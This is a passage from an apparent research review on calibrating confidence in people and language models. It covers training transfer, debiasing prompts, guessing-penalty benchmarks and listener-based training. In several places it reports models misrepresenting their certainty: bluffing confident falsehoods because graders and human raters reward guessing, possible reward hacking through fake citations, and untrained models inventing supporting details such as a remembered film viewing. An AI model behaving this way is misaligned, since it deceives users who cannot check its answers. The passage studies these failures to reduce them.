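Transfer also looked incomplete when the researchers checked whether the model's confidence ratings were consistent across answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model shouldn't give one answer 70% confidence and another 60%. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar subjects they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than the RLVR model's.

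Training on mathematics transferred less well. On five sets of other questions, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR reduced ECE to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21.

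### When the question asks for a comparison

Steyvers and colleagues tested a new format by asking the model which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained some models on this comparison task, some on stating a confidence percentage for one question at a time, and some on both. In the comparison training, the correct choice was the question on which the model's ten sampled answers agreed more. The table gives simple averages over the three unfamiliar subjects.

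| | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | Comparisons won by the question with more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | | | |
| No training | 0.22 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Stating confidence | 0.19 | 0.70 | 58% |
| Comparing questions | 0.22 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.74 | 73% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | | | |
| No training | 0.23 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Stating confidence | 0.12 | 0.67 | 56% |
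| Comparing questions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 69% |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.70 | 66% |

Training on one task did not improve performance on the other. It's not surprising that comparison training failed to improve calibration, because its examples contain no percentages. But if both tasks used the same information, comparison training should have improved discrimination, because a model that has learned which of two questions it is more likely to get right should also be able to give that question a higher confidence percentage.

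Asking a model to state its confidence and asking it to compare two questions can give conflicting results. After training on stated confidence, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.73 on TruthfulQA, but when it compared pairs of questions in which it got one right and the other wrong, it chose the one it got right only 44% of the time. On LegalBench, its AUROC was lower, at 0.63, but it chose correctly in 74% of pairs. The pairs were not a random sample of questions, so the two measures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a developer who wants a model to rank questions should test it in the format it will use.

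Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama did slightly worse on comparisons than it did after training on comparisons alone. Neither model recovered its original calibration on TruthfulQA, where joint training left ECE at 0.13 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.18 for Llama.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines and that joint training leads them to share some information between them. That is plausible for GPT-4.1-mini, but joint training probably also gave the models more examples. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, researchers would need to compare models trained on one task with models trained on both, using the same total number of examples.

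The evidence for training on several subjects has the same problem. Models that learned comparisons from one subject barely improved on the other two, while a model that learned them from all three improved by about 7 percentage points on new subjects. But that model had three times as many training pairs and was tested on different questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also recommends more varied training data, though its experiments did not test this.

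### Why the causes may differ

Calibration training transfers in broadly similar ways in people and models. Training in one subject helps somewhat in another, transfer to a new format is less reliable, and there is some evidence that varied training helps. This similarity alone does not show that recognition failure also occurs in models, or that the same remedies will work.

The results on TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA suggest that the models carried low confidence into subjects where it wasn't needed. This differs from recognition failure, in which a petroleum student doesn't apply a useful lesson from the quiz elsewhere. Reminding a model with this problem of its training could make its confidence even less accurate. The closest human parallel is the analysts, who became more doubtful about statements they already doubted too much.

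Failure to transfer between stating confidence and comparing questions looks more like recognition failure, because the model had learned something relevant and did not use it. Researchers could test this by having a model trained on stated confidence write a percentage for each question before choosing between them. If its choices improved, it already had the information it needed but had not used it when asked for a comparison. If they did not improve, the percentages must be less informative in the new format, and a reminder would not help.

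Steyvers and colleagues compare their results with research on the human brain, which finds that people judge their own performance using both general processes and processes specific to an ability such as memory or perception. The comparison is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but a person who fails to transfer a lesson can often state the lesson and apply it after a hint. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters without necessarily giving it a rule that it could state or recall.

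Varied training may therefore help people notice that the same advice applies to different tasks, and help models by making it harder for them to do well by always giving about the same confidence. The benefit for models depends on the subjects differing in difficulty. Steyvers and colleagues trained on three very different subjects, but their filtering had left mostly questions that the model got wrong, so even the combined training set gave it little practice at being confident. Developers who want calibration to transfer should include subjects in which the model is usually right as well as ones in which it is often wrong.

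## Instructions that reduce overconfidence, in people and in prompts

In all the training described so far, someone checks a set of answers and uses the results to correct the confidence given to later ones. Other techniques change what a person does before stating a confidence, so they don't require checked answers. They could help with questions that nobody can check yet, and a developer could put them in a prompt without retraining the model.

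### Reasons against the chosen answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that overconfidence comes partly from how people search their memories. Once people lean toward an answer, they look mainly for evidence that supports it and give little weight to the rest. If so, making them look for contrary evidence should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

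In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-option questions in the usual way. For ten more of similar difficulty, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option before choosing, and rated how strong each reason was, which took about three minutes per question. Overconfidence fell from 9 points to 3, roughly the improvement that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had achieved with feedback. Less than half of the drop came from lower confidence, which fell on average from 72% to 70%. The rest came from a rise in the share of right answers from 63% to 67%, which could be due to chance.

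The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People answered 30 questions as usual. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then rated their confidence.

| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration term of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the answer | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
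| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. This also makes it unlikely that extra effort alone would have helped. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only writing reasons against an answer improved calibration, since only the group that did this showed a statistically significant improvement. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, 0.006. But another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, did not improve.

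Even the successful instruction reduced overconfidence by only about 2 points, and people found it hard to follow. The researchers left out 11 participants who had written mostly supporting reasons when asked for contrary ones.

People also made little use of the objections they wrote. In the first experiment, their confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason they gave for the chosen answer (0.66), but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections made people less confident in general, while supporting evidence still determined which answers they were surest of.

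Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, raised the related worry that people asked for reasons against their answer may take the request as a hint to give lower numbers, which would make them underconfident on an easy test. They therefore tried a procedure meant to make people think harder about their confidence without pushing it in either direction. They had 175 people sort 50 questions into between three and six piles according to how sure they were, and only then give each pile a percentage. The sorters were about 12 points overconfident, the same as people who had rated these questions in the usual way. They said "100%" less often, but about a fifth of the answers they gave it to were still wrong.

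### Imagining that a plan has failed

A premortem applies a similar idea to plans. Before the work starts, people imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested this in 2010 with 178 students who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to *The premortem*, imagining failure lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The study measured confidence but not calibration, so the exercise might have lowered confidence in a good plan just as much.

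The premortem's reputation also comes partly from a misreading of research from 1989. Klein wrote that this research found people were 30% better at correctly identifying why something would happen if they imagined that it already had. *The premortem* points out that the research did not assess the quality of the reasons.

Some evidence suggests that premortems improve the plans themselves. *Improving Planning* reports an experiment in which teams drawn from 52 army cadets planned six field exercises under time pressure, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military procedure. The teams committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. In a second experiment with 72 people, a premortem and a worst-case exercise produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions, so the benefit may not depend on imagining that the plan has already failed. Veinott (2020)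 notes that few controlled, randomised experiments have tested such techniques.

### Comparing an answer with a bet

In the equivalent bet test, an exercise from the commercial course that Kelly and Mandel studied, people choose between betting on their answer and spinning a wheel that wins as often as they claim to be right. If they give a 90% range, for example, the wheel wins 90% of the time. They widen the range if they would rather spin the wheel and narrow it if they would rather bet on the range, until they have no preference.

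Both options offer the same prize, so your dislike of risk should not affect the choice. If the prize is worth $u$ to you and $p$ is your real confidence, betting on the range is worth $pu$ and the wheel is worth $0.9u$, so the range is the better bet only if $p$ is above 0.9. When people instead choose between a bet on their own performance and a sure payment, dislike of risk can make them look underconfident. Even with two bets, someone who prefers known odds may choose the wheel too often.

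The test can correct a number that doesn't match what you believe, but not a mistaken belief. In earlier research that Koriat and colleagues describe, people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain, yet were willing to bet money on those answers. Someone that sure of a wrong answer will pass the test. Kelly and Mandel's study can't show how much the exercise helps, because the course combined it with other training.

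### Probabilities for every possible range

A different approach is to ask people for probabilities instead of a range. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all the possible values into intervals and had people give each one a probability, with a total of 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from these probabilities. Suppose someone gives 8% to values of 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. The calculation starts with the most likely interval and adds its neighbours until it reaches 90%, which gives a range of 51 to about 79.

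The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value, which should have been 90% of the time.

| What people estimated | People | Ordinary 90% ranges | Ranges calculated from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when American presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

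The midpoints of the calculated ranges were no closer to the truth, so people had not become better at estimating. Haran and colleagues argued that the method made people consider values they would otherwise have overlooked. As evidence, they reported that people who had used the method gave wider ordinary ranges afterward, averaging 21 years instead of 16 for the presidents.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself made people seem less overconfident. People may put a few per cent in every box on the form, even for values they think impossible, which widens the calculated range without changing their beliefs. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons had all participants make a best guess about something like a football score and measured their confidence in that guess in the same way. Only some participants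 also filled in the probabilities.

Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier result but found nearly the opposite. In nine experiments, they compared people who filled in the probabilities with a group given no extra task. Filling in the probabilities changed how likely people thought their guess was to be right or nearly right by between -1 and +5 points. Five of the increases were statistically significant, and the one decrease was not. People were already overconfident, so the exercise usually made their overconfidence worse. It made no difference whether they guessed before or after filling in the probabilities. Hu and Simmons also could not replicate the finding that the method widens the ordinary ranges people give afterward.

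Their other attempts to make people consider alternatives did little better. Asking for a second and third guess raised people's confidence in the first one. Having people tick every range that might contain the answer, without giving probabilities, slightly lowered confidence in one experiment and had no effect in two others. When people ticked the ranges and then gave them probabilities, confidence rose again. Hu and Simmons think dividing up the probability reinforces people's existing view by showing them how little they have given to the alternatives.

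These findings are compatible with the table above. Hu and Simmons found in most of their tests that the calculated ranges were wider than the ones people gave directly. An engineer who needs a range that contains the true value more often therefore has good reason to use the method, even though it does not make people doubt their best guess.

### An hour of training for forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, a research team called the Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. It gave some of its forecasters, chosen at random, up to an hour of training. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible, revise forecasts as evidence arrived and watch for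 common biases. Later versions added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

The trained forecasters had better Brier scores in every year. These scores use Brier's original formula, which runs from 0 to 2.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

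*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* analysed almost 500,000 forecasts from the competition's first three years. It found that forecasters were overconfident by 3 points on average. Those with neither training nor a team, who are the better comparison group, were overconfident by 4.3 points.

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
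| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training worked mainly by lowering confidence and teamwork mainly by raising accuracy. The effect of the hour-long training lasted all year, though the Brier scores that forecasters received throughout the year may have helped to maintain it.

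The project assigned forecasters to the whole course or to none of it, so we can't tell which part of the training worked. The course combined instruction with a practice test and feedback on it. Every forecaster, trained or not, also had to assign a probability to each possible outcome and could see a ranking by score. Even the untrained people working alone were only about half as overconfident as people in earlier studies, and the reason can't be determined from the data.

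Chang and colleagues tried to identify which parts of the training improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the course's principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparisons with similar past events were the most accurate. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and such comparisons may be easiest to make on questions that are easier to forecast. Forecasts that involved reviewing past mistakes had the worst scores, probably because people review their mistakes after a bad forecast.

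Better evidence comes from an alternative course that some forecasters took in the first year. It taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much like the techniques described above. It improved Brier scores by 11%, as much as the main course did, but had no effect on overconfidence. Considering other possibilities may therefore have improved forecasts without making forecasters' confidence more realistic. The main course warned people directly about overconfidence, and that warning may have lowered their confidence. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from effort, since trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often in the first year, and people who revised more often tended to score better.

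### Asking a model for doubts

A prompt can tell a language model to list objections, name alternatives or reflect before it states a confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested one such instruction by having a version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to give right answers, write an analysis of its uncertainty. This improved the model's calibration only slightly, and its confidence on familiar questions must still have averaged about 97% after the analysis. The calibration reward (RLCR) improved calibration far more, so writing about uncertainty is evidently a poor substitute for training a model to state calibrated confidence.

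Asking for alternatives in a prompt can also make the answers worse. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to give one diagnosis for a patient's symptoms, then prompted it to give three. Its leading diagnosis was right 32% of the time, compared with 55% when it gave one. For a version trained only on right answers, the figure fell from 50% to 42%.

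Reasoning before stating a confidence has clearer benefits. It was associated with much better discrimination in Finlay and colleagues' larger model, and with a weaker hard–easy effect in the models that Michael and colleagues tested.

But reasoning can also make a model look more confident than it should be. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities became high once the model had written its conclusion, even if the argument was poor. The model's own text had become evidence for its answer, much as a supporting reason is for a person. The usual way of training models to reason rewards only correct answers, and in *Beyond Binary Rewards* this made calibration on unfamiliar subjects worse. None of these comparisons varied only the length of the reasoning, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would raise or lower a model's confidence.

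### Training a model to give several answers

Puri and colleagues went beyond prompting and trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If $y_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $q_i$ is the confidence in it, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{3}y_i-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose the model suggests tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and only tuberculosis is right. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.18. The reward is 1 for the right answer minus that average, or $1-0.18=0.82$. With a single answer, the formula is the same as RLCR's. The researchers also trained a version that was rewarded only for right answers.

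The table gives the accuracy and calibration of the model's leading answer on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on short programming tasks.

| Training | Diagnosis: accuracy | ECE | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Programming: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, one answer | 50% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.48 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Right answers only, three answers | 42% | 0.16 | 19% | 0.38 | 49% | 0.54 |
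| RLCR, one answer | 55% | 0.02 | 17% | 0.13 | 27% | 0.53 |
| RLCR, three answers | 43% | 0.01 | 19% | 0.31 | 48% | 0.37 |

The two versions trained only on right answers are the closest parallel to the human experiments, because neither had any calibration training. Giving three answers halved ECE on diagnosis and reduced it somewhat on HotpotQA. On diagnosis, accuracy fell by 8 points, so the better calibration must have come from confidence falling much further. (The programming figures need caution. A model that was right 49% of the time and completely sure of every answer would have an ECE of 0.51, but the table has 0.54.)

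With RLCR, giving three answers improved calibration on programming but made it much worse on HotpotQA. Assuming most of the calibration error on HotpotQA was overconfidence, average confidence in the leading answer rose from about 30% to 50%, while accuracy stayed below 20%. Puri and colleagues found that even after training, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

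Participants in Hu and Simmons's experiments also became more confident after dividing up probability, but the model's error has a simpler cause. The participants' ranges covered every possible value, so their probabilities had to total 100%. The model's three answers left out most of the possibilities. Developers could try adding a "none of these" entry, so that the model can assign probability to the possibilities it left out.

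Despite the low ECE on diagnosis, the confidence scores from both RLCR versions were also of very little help in deciding which diagnoses to check. Both versions had a Brier score of 0.24 for the leading diagnosis, and a model that gave every leading diagnosis the same well-chosen confidence would have scored about 0.25.

### Biased search or doubtful wording

Whether the human technique should carry over to models depends on whether they have the fault it is meant to correct, and they do show something like a biased search. Puri and colleagues found that rewarding a model for a single right answer narrowed the range of diagnoses it produced. When they drew 30 diagnoses for each patient, that model gave about four different ones, while a model trained to give three answers gave about eight. The first model's attempts also repeated much of the same reasoning, even when they reached different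 answers.

But Koriat and colleagues described a somewhat different bias, in which people can produce an objection and then ignore it. In the results with the written analysis, a page of doubts hardly changed the stated percentage, which suggests that models may do this too. The doubts may also have been unrelated to the model's chance of being right. A model is trained on a lot of cautious writing and can produce plausible objections to any answer, including a correct one.

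A developer can test whether a model uses its objections as evidence or only reacts to their doubtful wording by replacing the objections in some responses with irrelevant ones of equal length before the model states its confidence. If confidence falls just as far, the model is reacting to the wording. If real objections lower confidence more, and mainly for wrong answers, the model is using them as evidence. Until a prompt passes such a test, it is safest to assume that it works only as a hint to give lower numbers, as Fischhoff and colleagues feared reasons against an answer might work in people.

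## How graders and audiences shape the confidence that is expressed

People sometimes knowingly express more or less confidence than they have because of how others will react. An intelligence analyst may hedge a sound forecast to avoid blame, and a student may bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns no marks. Better self-knowledge would not fix either problem, because both come from incentives.

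### Calibrated, faithful and useful

A speaker's statements of confidence are calibrated if they match outcomes over many cases. They are faithful if they match the speaker's internal confidence, and useful if they help the listener decide what to do. Suppose a doctor feels 60% sure of each of 100 diagnoses, and 80 of them are right. Saying "60%" every time would be faithful but underconfident, while "80%" would be calibrated but not faithful. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th," which could be both calibrated and faithful but is not useful.

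A faithful estimate can also mislead if the wording is vague. *Value of Precision* (2017) gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which American military planners judged to have a 30% chance of success. In their written report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

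Faithfulness is harder to check than calibration in a language model. Token probabilities and repeated samples can give different estimates of the model's internal confidence, so a stated 70% may match one but not the other.

### Intelligence forecasts that were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast from 0 to 10 in internal drafts, and outside experts later determined what had happened. The forecasts were very good, with 94% on the right side of 50%, but underconfident by about 8 percentage points on average. Events that analysts rated 75% likely, for example, tended to happen more than 75% of the time.

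The analysts were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones (a median of 11 points compared with 4), although people usually become overconfident when questions get harder. They were also more underconfident when the forecast mattered more to policymakers (7 points compared with 4). Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and officials, and know the consequences of a mistake on an important issue. The analysts were still willing to commit themselves, since they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

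A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts. It also found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. It found no sign that the forecasts were good mainly because the topics were easy.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but neither study varied how much blame analysts faced. Kelly and Mandel had a chance to test it with their anonymous quiz about city populations. They expected analysts to be overconfident before the course because no manager would criticise their answers. Instead, the analysts were underconfident on the true/false statements, perhaps because caution at work had become a habit.

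Whatever the cause, warning such analysts about overconfidence is likely to make their calibration worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence agencies for issuing such warnings without first measuring whether their analysts are overconfident or underconfident. It predicts that indiscriminate warnings will mostly produce underconfidence, which leaves policymakers with less information.

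Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by changing 75% to 90%, 60% to 75%, 25% to 10% and so on. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.6, although they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it. The corrected numbers might no longer be what the analyst believed. They could also be less useful, because a minister who has learned to read this office's "75%" as 90% would read a corrected "90%" as near certainty. The correction also turns 90% into 100%, which leaves no room for doubt.

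### Whether audiences prefer confident advisers

Audiences tend to prefer confident advisers when they can't easily check the advice. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone had people compare two financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident, but people mostly preferred him and thought he knew more.

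People's preference for confident speakers can reverse once they learn about mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses' testimony. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. But an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that point than if they had been unsure, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible.

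Research on AI users points the same way. *LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which overconfidence did lasting damage to users' trust in an AI system, and a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to over-rely on a model's answers. So the reward for sounding confident depends on whether the audience finds out who was right, and people who ask a chatbot an obscure question often never find out.

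### Tests that reward guessing

Automated graders can check responses against the right answer, but most still encourage bluffing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The scoring guide for the tenth, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer a model that always guesses when unsure over an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

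The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions give a confidence threshold $t$. As in the exam that helped explain RLCR's reward, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering with a 60% chance of being right then earns an expected $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points, so it is better to abstain and earn 0.

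| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks, because a few specialised honesty tests won't matter much if every prominent ranking still rewards guessing. They also argue that the threshold must be explicit, so that a single model could in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Otherwise, a model that rarely guesses would do best under a heavy penalty, and one that guesses often would do best under a light penalty.

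There are objections to both the diagnosis and the remedy. A model may state a falsehood because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for guessing, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them experimentally. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds that users might soon leave ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. This is only a prediction, and the witness experiments suggest it would hold best for users who rarely discover the model's mistakes.

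### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A stated penalty can only work if models take it into account. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 1,000 short factual questions with 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. Instead of a penalty, Moon used an equivalent scoring rule that gave $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a threshold of 75% ($t = 0.75$), all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time.

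Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This apparent caution had little to do with the penalty. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold. Some declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

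Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be right. A model told "70%" should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this failure, because the models no longer had to estimate the probability themselves.

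Larger models respond to thresholds, but not well enough. Moon describes a 2026 follow-up by Kalai's team in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had always abstained. Moon also cites research in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Yet GPT-4o does use its confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that its internal confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, even when the prompt gave no threshold. GPT-4o seems to have its own standard for when to answer and to follow the stated threshold only loosely.

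A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model by estimating the chance that each answer is right and withholding any answer whose estimate is below $t$. Moon found that this did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the estimates had been calibrated on the same kind of question. It did worse than the line at 75%, with estimates calibrated on a different set of questions. As with other calibration training, the correction did not transfer reliably.

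Developers can also train models to say "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for that answer to reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training one model to follow many thresholds is harder. Moon trained a model on examples with two thresholds, but it did not follow new ones consistently. Until that improves, developers may do better to train for one penalty that suits the product.

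### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining or giving a partly right answer earns 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

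The table shows three models from the original test and a later one from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The wrong-answer shares are approximate because they come from combining the published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
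| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

Right-or-wrong grading would put GPT-5 ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus, while the penalty reverses their order. The penalty doesn't make the score a pure measure of restraint, though. Claude Fable 5.1 scores far higher than Claude 4.1 Opus mainly because it knows more. Among the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 73%, compared with about 49% for the older model. (The questions that a stronger model misses are probably harder, so these percentages don't compare like with like.)

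The benchmark also shows that a model can avoid errors without being useful. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 in the original test. On the later leaderboard, the very small MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, at 1%.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the rankings that developers care about to include penalties, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, includes it among the ten tests in its general ranking of models, though the other nine may still reward guessing.

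### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade answers by comparing them, and they may reward a confident tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite evidence from Zhou and colleagues that models trained this way are worse calibrated than models that have only been pretrained. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the raters' choices, which penalised hedging. A rater who can't check an answer is like someone choosing between two financial advisers without a record of their mistakes.

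Moon's comparison of training stages fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence was about 9 percentage points higher after preference training than after the earlier supervised fine-tuning. But the four model families had similar training, and nobody varied the preference data alone. Moon measured overconfidence from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, so the result is not direct evidence about tone. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training also reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories.

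The damage to calibration may be fairly shallow. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which preference-trained models looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single "temperature", which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. If one adjustment is enough, the model must still have had information about which answers were likely to be right. This fits the idea that poor calibration is often a problem of translating confidence into numbers.

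### Training on the listener's response

If audiences can teach a model to bluff, a developer could use a better-informed audience to teach it not to. LACIE, from 2024, does this with two models, a speaker and a listener:

1. The speaker gives several answers to each trivia question, in words that convey different degrees of confidence.
2. The researchers delete the answer itself from each response, so the listener has to go by the wording. The listener then accepts or rejects the response.
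3. The researchers check the answer. They rank a right answer that the listener accepted equal to a wrong one that it rejected. A right answer that it rejected comes next, and a wrong answer that it accepted comes last.
4. They train the speaker to prefer the higher-ranked responses.

This method resembles ordinary preference training, except that the ranking also depends on whether the answer was right. When people judged the trained model's answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before training, and about as many right ones. The model also declined to answer more often, so its answers were more reliable, but it gave fewer right answers overall.

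LACIE does not guarantee faithfulness. The trained model used a more authoritative tone and more detail when it was right, and the untrained models often invented supporting details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. LACIE would still give the top rank to a right answer if an invented memory persuaded the listener to accept it.

*Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with longer texts, which make many claims. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The method has two stages, and the first aims at faithfulness. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merges them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. The researchers then fine-tune the original model to write paragraphs like the merged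 one.

The second stage trains the model to write paragraphs that are useful to a reader. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The reward is −0.51 if the reader gives the right answer 60%, but −1.20 if the paragraph is so vague that the reader gives it only 30%. Because this score is proper, the model also lowers its expected reward by making the reader too sure. Llama 2 7B trained this way was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement in calibration carried over to writing biographies.

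Later methods mostly returned to scoring the numerical confidence that the model states. RLCR, for example, rewards a stated 70% according to whether the answer is right, regardless of how a reader would understand it. This is simpler because it needs no simulated listener, but it doesn't cover answers that convey confidence through tone or detail.

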